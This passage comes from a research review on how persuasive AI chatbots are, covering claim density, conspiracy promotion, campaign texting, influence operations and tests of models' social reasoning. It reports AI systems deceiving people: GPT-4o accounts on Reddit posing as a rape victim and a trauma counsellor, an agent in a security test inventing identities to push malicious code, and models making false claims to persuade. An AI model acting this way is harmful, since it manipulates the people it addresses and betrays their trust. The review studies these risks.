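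| Imitation training, Llama | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Information instruction | +2.3 on average | −10 to −16 in GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o |
| Instruction to use invented information, Llama 405B | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

Size was an exception, because larger models given the same later training were both more persuasive and more accurate. The conflict between persuasion and accuracy therefore doesn't seem to come from capability itself. It appeared when developers or users pushed a model towards persuasion, perhaps because a model that has to produce 25 supporting claims runs out of accurate ones.

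Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were a by-product of this push and did not cause the persuasion. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, more inaccurate claims did not predict a larger effect. They also note that telling the Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. That test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

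Listeners offered little protection against false claims. In the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much as people who heard accurate ones. Claim density also predicted persuasion less well when the researchers counted only accurate claims (an R² of 0.75) than when they counted all claims.

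### Conspiracy theories

Research on conspiracy theories shows both the benefit and the danger of factual persuasion. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell and was still lower two months later. The result was encouraging because it suggested that evidence could move even people whom others had given up on.

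*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with an AI that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Participants chose a theory they were unsure about, then talked with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the AI argued against the theory, which replicates the earlier finding. But belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it, and participants rated that AI as more informative. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards complied 97% of the time and promoted the theories almost as effectively.

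The results were not completely symmetrical, since debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points and promotion moved only 7% that far. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also lowered belief to below its starting level, so people still responded to evidence after the AI had promoted those claims.

The researchers then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking remained about as effective as before, but the increase in belief from promotion fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The share of clearly false claims in promotion fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Averaged across debunking and promotion, the number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed, from 12.6 to 12.0. Claim density alone therefore can't explain the weaker effect, and false claims seem to have made promotion more persuasive.

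A difference in subject matter may explain why this result looks inconsistent with the policy experiments. An honest persuader can cite true facts on either side of a question such as the minimum wage. But fact-checking found about nine in ten of the conspiracy theories to be false, and a persuader that can't invent evidence has little to offer in support of a false theory. Requiring accuracy may therefore make a system only slightly less persuasive when it argues for a defensible position and much less persuasive when it doesn't, which is what a safeguard should do. However, the test relied on the cooperation of the person writing the instructions, who could leave the accuracy requirement out. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

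### Opinions and actions

The mechanism also seems to change when the aim is to get someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. The information instruction was among the best of eight at increasing support for the petition and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points over the control group. A combined instruction, which let the model choose among all the strategies, raised signing most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how to act, at 21.2.

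Conditions in which people said they had learned more changed opinions more but did not produce more signatures. This may be because the two effects came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not support the cause and needed reasons to support it, while signatures came mostly from existing supporters, who needed prompting to act.

The eight strategies produced such similar numbers of signatures that it would be hard to find a strong relation between those numbers and anything else. The evidence against information as an explanation is therefore only moderate. Even so, how well a system changes opinions is a poor guide to how well it gets people to act.

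### What a more capable system could improve

A more capable system could write more claims per minute, but the other person would still have to read them. In the expert study, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a conversation of roughly 14 minutes. Someone reading at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, would spend eight of those minutes reading. If they wrote nothing and read for all 14, they could read about 3,400 words. At the AI's usual rate of about one claim every 50 words, they would read about 67 claims instead of 37.

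Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 lowered its effect by 4.2 percentage points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. If the same relation held for increases, going from 37 claims to 67 would add only about 2 points. Going to about 110, which would match the constrained AI's rate of one claim every 30 words, would add about 4. Even that is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that people absorb a hundred facts in a quarter of an hour. A system could get around the limit by talking to someone many times, but making more claims within one conversation wouldn't add much to its effect.

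Choosing better claims would not take any more of the listener's time. How much more persuasive this could make a system depends on why claims work, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave open. If each claim adds a little weight, the system could replace weak claims with strong ones, but it would still need a fair number of them. If a long list persuades because it makes the case look strong, choosing well would hardly help. Choosing well would help most if a long list works because it is more likely to include the one argument that matters to this listener, since a system that could identify that argument in advance could make it in a sentence.

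The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive with barely any extra claims, which is some evidence that better selection of claims helps. Personal data and the same method applied to commercial models brought only small gains, which suggests that today's systems cannot yet do much by choosing claims better. Current models may be poor at predicting how a particular person will react, or people may differ less in what persuades them than we tend to think. An experiment could separate these explanations by fixing the number of claims and letting models of increasing capability choose them. If the persuasive effect kept rising, people's limited reading speed would not protect them from a superintelligence.

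## Checking whether persuasion in tests carries over to ordinary life

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with the persuader. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone's attention, and even a system that chose its claims perfectly would have no effect on someone who never opened its message.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from political science: voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most research on AI persuasion, the paper notes, has measured only acceptance. We can divide receiving and accepting into six smaller steps. The system has to reach a person, who then has to pay attention and trust the source enough to listen. The conversation has to change their view, the change has to last until it matters, and they have to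 act on it. People drop out at every step, so the effect on society is roughly the product of the success rates at all six, and a very low rate at any one of them is enough to make the effect tiny.

### A million text messages

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, used AI chatbots to text voters. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

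Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and gets the same response rate, which leads to 17,000 conversations. If each conversation moved the voter by 12.9 percentage points, as the AI did in the contest with expert persuaders, the average shift across everyone texted would be 0.22 points. If we count only the 1.9 points that remained months later, the average would be 0.03 points.

| Assumption | Average shift at once (pp) | Months later (pp) |
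|---|---|---|
| 1.7% reply, and all have a full conversation | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1.7% reply, but only 10–20% of them have a full conversation | 0.02–0.04 | 0.003–0.006 |
| 1.7% reply, and each moves from 45 to 100 on the scale | 0.94 | Unknown |
| 17% reply, and all have a full conversation | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| All already use an AI assistant, and 10% discuss the issue with it | 1.3 | 0.19 |

The reply rate limits the result most. Doubling the reply rate would help as much as doubling the persuasive effect, but the persuasive effect has much less room to grow. Even a persuader that moved every replier from 45 to the top of the scale would shift the average by less than one point.

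The 0.22 is also probably too high. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such chatbots, said in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. The second row of the table also assumes that the texts have no effect on the 983,000 voters who did not reply, but unwanted texts may annoy them. If each of them moved 0.22 points the other way, the campaign would gain nothing.

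Other campaigns got fewer replies. A group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor told Wisconsin Public Radio that it texted more than 1.1 million people before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election and heard back from just over 10,000, or about 0.9%. Santalucia put the usual response rate at 5–10%, but he also told KERA News that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Part of the gap may come from texting the same people more than once.

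A campaign that wants people to act may get more out of the same replies. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. With the larger effect, 17,000 conversations would produce about 3,350 extra signatures. That would be useful to a small charity, even though the effect on average opinion would be too small to see. But these participants were also paid to talk, and the researchers suggest that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle.

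### The price of a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured how much it costs to get people to chat with a bot by advertising through Meta, which owns Facebook. After spending $199.74, they had 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the total cost to $2.64 per conversation.

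If each conversation had an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month, as in their survey experiments, these methods would cost $74 and $53 per persuaded voter. Recruiting through the survey site Prolific would cost $48. The researchers estimate that ordinary video ads cost $100. Simon cites these estimates as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap.

However, the comparison assumes that only 1% of the ads' effect in a survey would survive in real life, while the chatbot would keep its full effect. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect would survive, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%. If both methods kept 14% of their effect, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot, with users recruited through unpaid ads, would cost more than $500. The same reduction may not be right for the chatbot, because people who choose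 to start a chat may be more attentive than people who have to sit through an ad. The researchers disclose both assumptions, but the chatbot's apparent price advantage depends on them.

The other problem was scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (about 0.9%) wrote two or more messages. Chen, Kalla and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, or about 440 per million people.

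The chatbots in these experiments were also no more persuasive than videos. In one experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect on views about immigration, immediately and five weeks later. In the other, real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as a chatbot or slightly more so. The models were two versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025, and newer systems might be more persuasive.

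### Voters in three countries

In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots argued for real candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. For the American experiment, researchers recruited 2,306 citizens before the vote and told them they were talking to an AI. The median conversation lasted about six minutes. According to CBS News, pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, while pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters by almost 4 points.

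Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that a conversation with a chatbot was about four times as persuasive as television ads from recent presidential elections. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chen, Kalla and colleagues' finding that chatbots only matched ads, because they studied policies and randomly assigned people to an ad or a chatbot within the same experiment. A comparison with ads from earlier elections also reflects differences between the voters and the races, so "four times" is a rough guide at best.

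We can also use these results to estimate changed votes. At the American rate of one changed vote per 25 participants, the 17,000 conversations from a million texts would change 680 stated votes. At the rate of one in ten found in Canada and Poland, they would change 1,700. If the effect on votes faded as the effect on ratings did in the United States, where a third remained after a month, about 230 of the 680 would be left. Together with the 440 per million from the Meta calculation, this suggests an effect of hundreds of votes per million people contacted, which could decide a very close race but few others. All of these figures assume that people who answer a text are as easy to persuade as people in a paid study, and that they vote as they say they will.

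Chen, Kalla and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself to some of these voters as a human and to others as an AI, and found no difference in how much it persuaded them. People may still be less willing to start talking to an AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the US and UK imagined a campaign contacting them through a person or a chatbot, and the study reports a penalty for using AI. Distrust may therefore do more to prevent conversations than to make them less persuasive.

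### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI persuasion outside experiments. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won his Senate race after an ad showed him plotting with other left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse labelled "definitely not communism". Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, suggested in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that such ads failed partly because they were absurd, and that effective ads are often true stories told by real people.

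Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI had changed many minds, the side using it most should have beaten its polls. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence that AI-generated ads did not transform the election, but much weaker evidence about the kind of persuasion the experiments measured. The ads were still videos, which AI mostly made quicker and cheaper to produce. The Republicans might also have done worse without them. The chatbot campaigns described above were Democratic, so any effect they had would have pushed the result in the same direction as the polling error, but it would have been far too small to explain four points.

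An election result could not reveal an effect of 0.22 points. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 200,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A campaign that texts a million people could run this experiment by not texting a random part of its list, then surveying both groups or comparing their turnout in public voting records. The campaigns have instead published counts of replies, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

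Tadepalli also cites the low reply rate and a figure that only 10–20% of those who reply stay for an hour or more. The low reply rate is a real weakness. But an hour is about four times as long as the median conversation in the expert study. The 10–20% figure comes from Santalucia, who sells the service, not from the campaign that reported the 1.7% reply rate. If that figure is right, a few voters are remarkably willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

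### Influence operations

Governments that secretly try to influence foreign voters have strong reasons to use a persuasive system and little reason to be honest. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, which means that none caught on with real audiences. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

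The midterms looked similar. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they got came from within their own circles, CNA reports. American intelligence agencies judged the foreign efforts they found to be minimal overall. These operations seem to have reached few people outside their own circles, so we can learn little from them about how persuasive their messages would have been to someone who read them.

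Developers can report only the operations they catch, and the clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. OpenAI's first report also covers models that are now old. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations, which leave far less public evidence than posts do. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that an operation's targets have a reason not to publicise it. The record is therefore fairly convincing about public posts, where a large real audience would be hard to hide, but it provides little evidence about private messages.

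### A forum where people wanted to be persuaded

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In a field experiment, researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o join in through anonymous accounts. Linch reports that these accounts seem to have been more successful at changing minds than 98% of real users. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

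OpenAI had tested the same model without deploying it. The model wrote arguments like those on the forum, and contractors' ratings placed them at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do.

That is possible, but the tests measured different things. OpenAI's contractors judged how persuasive an argument seemed, whereas the Zurich figure concerns people who changed their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues note that seeming persuasive and being persuasive are rarely correlated. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, claiming to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of their success may have come from these invented experiences, which would make it manipulation. An honest system could not use such lies. Linch argues that they make the experiment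 a more realistic guide to harmful uses, because a scammer's system could tell them too.

The accounts on the forum also didn't have to win anyone's attention, the obstacle that stopped the text campaigns, because everyone there had asked strangers to argue with them. The experiment suggests that AI persuasion can work outside a paid study when people are already listening.

People are harder to persuade when they have reason to be suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security test in July 2026 in which an AI agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting its malicious code. The maintainer refused. We can't infer from one refusal how often such attempts would succeed, especially since reviewing strangers' code with suspicion is part of a maintainer's job.

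### The sceptics and the replies to them

Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting someone's attention the hard part. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their views very strongly and trust the AI by default. Linch gives more weight to the small effects visible in the world than to the experiments, and so rates current systems overall below the professionals they beat in tests.

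With a reply rate of 1.7%, messages to strangers would have only a tiny effect on the whole population even if every conversation worked as well as it does in the laboratory. This supports doubts about how much such messages can achieve. But because we should expect small visible effects whether or not the conversations work, it does not support Tadepalli's stronger conclusion that persuasion in studies does not translate to the real world.

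One reply to the sceptics is that campaigns are not using the models in the most persuasive way. In the expert study, the AI wrote long messages full of facts, and it was less persuasive when researchers made it write short, slow ones. Convos, a company that runs campaign chatbots, has its bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, using only material the campaign has supplied. Vector trains its bots in long, empathetic listening, although in the 2025 experiments, models told to draw out people's views at length were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. But campaigns may have good reason to keep texts short, since the qualities that make a system persuasive in a long conversation may make it worse at starting one, and a stranger who receives 300 words about tax policy will probably delete them.

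Another reply is that few people have used these tools for persuasion yet. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Katie Harbath, a technology consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns are still experimenting. This makes the midterms a poor guide to later elections. Wider use wouldn't solve the problem of attention, though, and could make it worse if more campaigns text the same voters.

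The third reply, that influence is happening unnoticed, is harder to assess because a lack of evidence seems to count in its favour. Effects of a few tenths of a point could plausibly go unnoticed, since nobody has measured well enough to rule them out, but effects large enough to transform an election are much less likely to, because they should show up in polls or results.

### Assistants and companions

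Strangers often ignore a system that contacts them. People who already talk to a system every day don't need to be reached, and they have some reason to trust it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to stop a candidate she disliked from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of a member of the City Council. The voter had started the conversation, so no campaign had to persuade her to reply.

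The last row of the table shows how much this matters. If a million people use an assistant and one in ten discusses an issue with it, the average shift is 1.3 points, about six times as large as the text campaign's. If all of them discussed it, the shift would be 12.9 points immediately and 1.9 points months later. These figures assume that the assistant tries as hard to persuade people as it did in the experiments, but ordinary assistants aren't instructed to do this. The people who run the system, rather than a campaign that sends texts, are best placed to give that instruction.

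People can use an assistant without trusting it about politics. In a poll reported by Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 14% of respondents considered AI tools more accurate about candidates than the candidates' own information, 36% considered the candidates more accurate, and another 36% trusted neither. These figures come from a newsletter and are only a rough indication, but they suggest that many people would be wary of what an assistant told them about politics.

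The experiments described so far don't show what months of conversation with the same system would do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The effect of repeated conversations could also depend heavily on whether the shifts they produce add up. Suppose someone discusses an issue with an assistant once a month for a year, and each conversation leaves a lasting shift of 1.9 points. The lasting total would be about 23 points if the shifts add up, but still 1.9 if each conversation only renews the same shift. Even in the second case, the person's opinion would be shifted by well over 1.9 points for much of the year.

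There are reasons to expect either result. Chen, Kalla and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel attached to them. This seems especially likely for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Even a campaign's chatbot can sometimes make people feel close to it. Santalucia told CBS News about a woman who knew she was texting a "digital assistant" and, after 30 to 45 minutes, described coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone else. This is a seller's anecdote about one voter, and it is evidence that she confided in the chatbot, not that it changed her mind.

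Familiarity can also make people more careful. In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude lost part of its lead with each question, apparently because people learned from its mistakes. People can spot many of these mistakes quickly in a quiz because they often know the right answer. They can rarely spot mistakes in political advice as quickly, so a user could talk to a biased assistant for years without a clear sign that it was misleading them. The user also can't know what they would have believed if they had used a different assistant.

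Researchers could make that comparison by randomly assigning people assistants that lean in different directions on a harmless question, such as which of two equally good charities to support, and following their choices for a year. A control group with a neutral assistant would show how much people's preferences drift without persuasion. If the groups moved further apart every month, the 12.9 points from a single conversation would understate how much an everyday assistant could persuade people. If the gap levelled off after a few weeks, the greater danger would be a burst of persuasion just before a decision.

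## Testing how well a system understands people

An assistant that talks to someone every day could learn what they know, what worries them and what they are likely to do next. Whether it could use this to persuade them depends on its social reasoning. Tests of social reasoning can also help show whether personal data added so little to persuasion because models are poor at reading individuals.

A full test would show whether a system can track who knows what, infer what people want and feel, predict what they will do, and use all this during a conversation with them. Most tests use written questions about other people's minds and leave out live conversation.

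### Who knows what

In a false-belief task, a character believes something that the reader knows is wrong. For example, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she reads the label and believes the bag contains chocolate. To work out what she believes, a reader has to separate what is in the bag from what Sam can see, then infer what she would conclude. But a model could also get the right answer by matching a pattern, because psychologists have published many versions of this puzzle and the character believes the label in nearly all of them.

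Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) tested for this by changing details of the story. Kosinski had earlier found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%, and had concluded that such models did as well as nine-year-olds. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95%. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

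Another of Ullman's changes points even more clearly to pattern matching. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves, and both come back. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. The usual question is where John thinks the cat is, and the answer to that is the basket. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. A program that gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers, even though it scores over 99%.

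The argument is convincing about GPT-3.5's answers, but a model can fail an altered story for other reasons. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That is a gap in common sense about objects, and according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating the inference explicitly removes many of the errors. People are unreliable on these stories too. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed half of the alterations. Failing an altered story therefore can't prove that a model lacks theory of mind, unless we also say that those people lack it.

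Higher-order tasks test whether a system can follow what one person believes about another's beliefs. Suppose Ana is planning a surprise party for Ben and has told him they are having a quiet dinner. Ben finds an invitation but doesn't tell her. The statement "Ana thinks that Ben thinks they are having a quiet dinner" is true. Working that out requires keeping track of the party, Ben's discovery and Ana's ignorance of it. But a model could also answer "true" because the guest of honour in stories about surprise parties usually suspects nothing. An examiner could check for this by adding that Ana saw Ben pick up the invitation, which makes the statement false.

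In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 and people on true-or-false statements about seven new stories. The statements contained two to six nested mental states. GPT-4 got 89% right and people got 90%, but the human figure is based on the most common answer to each statement among about 50 people, from 29,259 answers in total. A majority is usually right more often than its individual members, so GPT-4 probably did better than the median participant.

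The paper's abstract also reports that GPT-4 beat adults at six nested states, 93% to 82%. But this comes from only 14 statements, each asked in four ways, and the difference was not statistically significant. At five nested states, people did significantly better, 98% to 82%. These results are for an old model, since GPT-4 was tested in January 2024.

### Intentions and emotions

Strachan and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people on five established tests. GPT-4 did better at recognising irony, taking hints, and explaining why characters in short stories say things they don't literally mean. Both got nearly everything right on questions about false beliefs. GPT-4 did about as well on new items that the researchers had written with the same logic as the published ones, so it had not just memorised the wording, though it could still have learned the structure.

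GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The examiner asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 saw that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew, which is strictly true. When the researchers instead asked whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time, so its low score was due to caution rather than a lack of understanding.

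On the same test, a weaker model, Meta's LLaMA2-70B, looked better than people. It scored almost perfectly, but the speaker never knows in this test, so a model can do that by always answering "didn't know". Strachan and colleagues then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 changed its answers accordingly, while LLaMA2 answered much as it did when the story gave no clue about what the speaker knew.

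Evidence on emotions is thinner. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a study in which six models took five tests of emotional intelligence, covering how people feel and manage their feelings. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The human figure comes from the studies that first validated the tests, so the models and the people did not take them under the same conditions. Someone also has to decide which feeling is correct in an emotion test, and a model trained on vast amounts of writing about feelings may be especially good at giving the conventional answer. Still, the 25-point gap is too wide to dismiss and suggests that models know more than most people about how emotions are supposed to work.

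Newer models have not mastered every written test. *CogToM* (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds. The results were very uneven, with persistent weaknesses in some kinds of question.

### Describing a mind and acting on the description

Someone can know what another person believes and still fail to use that knowledge. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured this gap with a set of stories called SimpleToM. In a story of this type, a sealed carton of milk has gone sour and a shopper takes it to the till. The examiner asks whether she knows the milk is sour, then whether she will pay or complain, and finally whether her action was reasonable.

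Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answered the question about knowledge correctly 99.4% of the time, the one about behaviour 28.9% of the time, and the one about reasonableness 26.2% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The model scored well below that on behaviour and reasonableness because it usually answered as if characters would act on facts that it had just correctly identified as unknown to them.

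A simple reminder of the character's mental state raised the model's accuracy on questions about behaviour to 63.2%, and a little extra training on related questions raised this to 69.7%. Showing the model solved examples also improved its accuracy on behaviour, to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy on reasonableness to 14.0%. The model already had much of the ability it seemed to lack, but needed prompting to use it.

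Saxena and colleagues tested three small models, each with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM but never exceeded 8.5 on OpenToM, a set of stories. The result is a good reason to distrust a single overall score, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the gap in leading systems.

A game designed at Google gives a better idea of that. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a baker and the other a chemist, and the words are "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". If both know each other's job, "mixture" is the natural choice. If only the baker knows both jobs, the baker should choose "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows the other's job, the researchers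 expect both to choose "house" because it is a common, neutral word.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time, whether one or both players knew the other's job. When only one player knew, most of the other 13 models succeeded only 20–30% of the time, and they often failed because the informed player chose its own word or the shared one. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time, so the weaker models beat chance but still usually failed. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini struggled unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew.

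This is good evidence that a leading model can act on what someone else doesn't know, at least in a simple case. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, which may have favoured it, and a model can coordinate more easily with a copy of itself than with a stranger. The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's job. Two sensible people might both choose the first word in alphabetical order, and Rocca and colleagues would count that as an accident. Without results from human players, we can't tell whether Gemini did better or worse than people would.

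People have done better than models when researchers have compared them in freer interaction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which models play characters and state their thoughts before each line. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly at understanding false beliefs.

### Predicting what people will do

A system that can predict how an audience will react could try a thousand messages on simulated listeners and send only the one that worked best.

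In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and it was about as accurate as human forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data.

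Experts did no better than GPT-4 at predicting the results of a large study of emotions and gender. For *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked GPT-4 and 119 experts to forecast those results. The correlation with the actual results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts' combined forecast. Combining forecasts cancels out many individual errors, so GPT-4 probably did better than most individual experts. GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.07, which shows how quickly this ability appeared. But this was a single study, and success on one topic may not carry over to others.

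A high correlation shows that a model can tell strong effects from weak ones, but not that it gets their size right. A model that predicted every effect to be twice its actual size would still have a perfect correlation. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) measured the size of the errors, using only results that became public after each model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, these errors are about 1.3 and 2 points. Vivalt did not compare the models with human forecasters, so we don't know whether Astra is more accurate than an economist.

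The newest models have improved only slightly. On those 21 papers, the average squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.023 for GPT-5.5 and 0.021 for Astra. For the papers that reported enough detail, Vivalt's figures imply that about two-fifths of Astra's squared error came from chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. A more capable system could reduce the rest.

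All of these forecasts concern averages, and models do much worse at predicting who will react differently. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* also reports low correlations for differences between ethnic groups and between men and women. Such differences are often small and experiments measure them badly, which probably explains some of the models' poor results. But a system that can't predict these differences can't make much use of a listener's personal details, which fits the small benefit of personal data in the persuasion experiments.

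We can estimate roughly how much rehearsal would add. Suppose the real effects of a campaign's possible messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s*, and the system's predictions correlate with those effects at *r*. If the system sends the message it predicts will work best, the expected gain over a random message is *r* × *m* × *s*, where *m* is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws exceeds the mean. *m* is about 1.6 for 12 messages and 2.5 for 100. If *s* is 1 percentage point and *r* is 0.85, the gain is about 1.4 points with 12 messages and 2.1 with 100. If *r* is 0.3, the gains are about 0.5 and 0.75 points.

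The lower figures may be closer to the truth, because the correlation of 0.85 came from experiments on very different subjects, and ranking a dozen similar drafts of one message is harder. The benefit of each extra draft also shrinks quickly. More varied drafts or better predictions would help a system more than additional drafts would.

Training on human data can improve a model's predictions without making the model larger. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million human answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its simulated answers matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's did. Greater intelligence can even make simulations less accurate. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites a finding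 that models with stronger reasoning behave more like the theoretical ideal than like the people they are meant to imitate. A forecasting system can avoid this problem by predicting people's mistakes instead of acting in their place.

Predictions are also less reliable outside surveys. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments in everyday settings with 78% accuracy, but their predictions were less accurate for those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. A persuader working on a divisive subject would therefore be testing messages on an inaccurate simulation of the audience.

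### Written cues and English speakers

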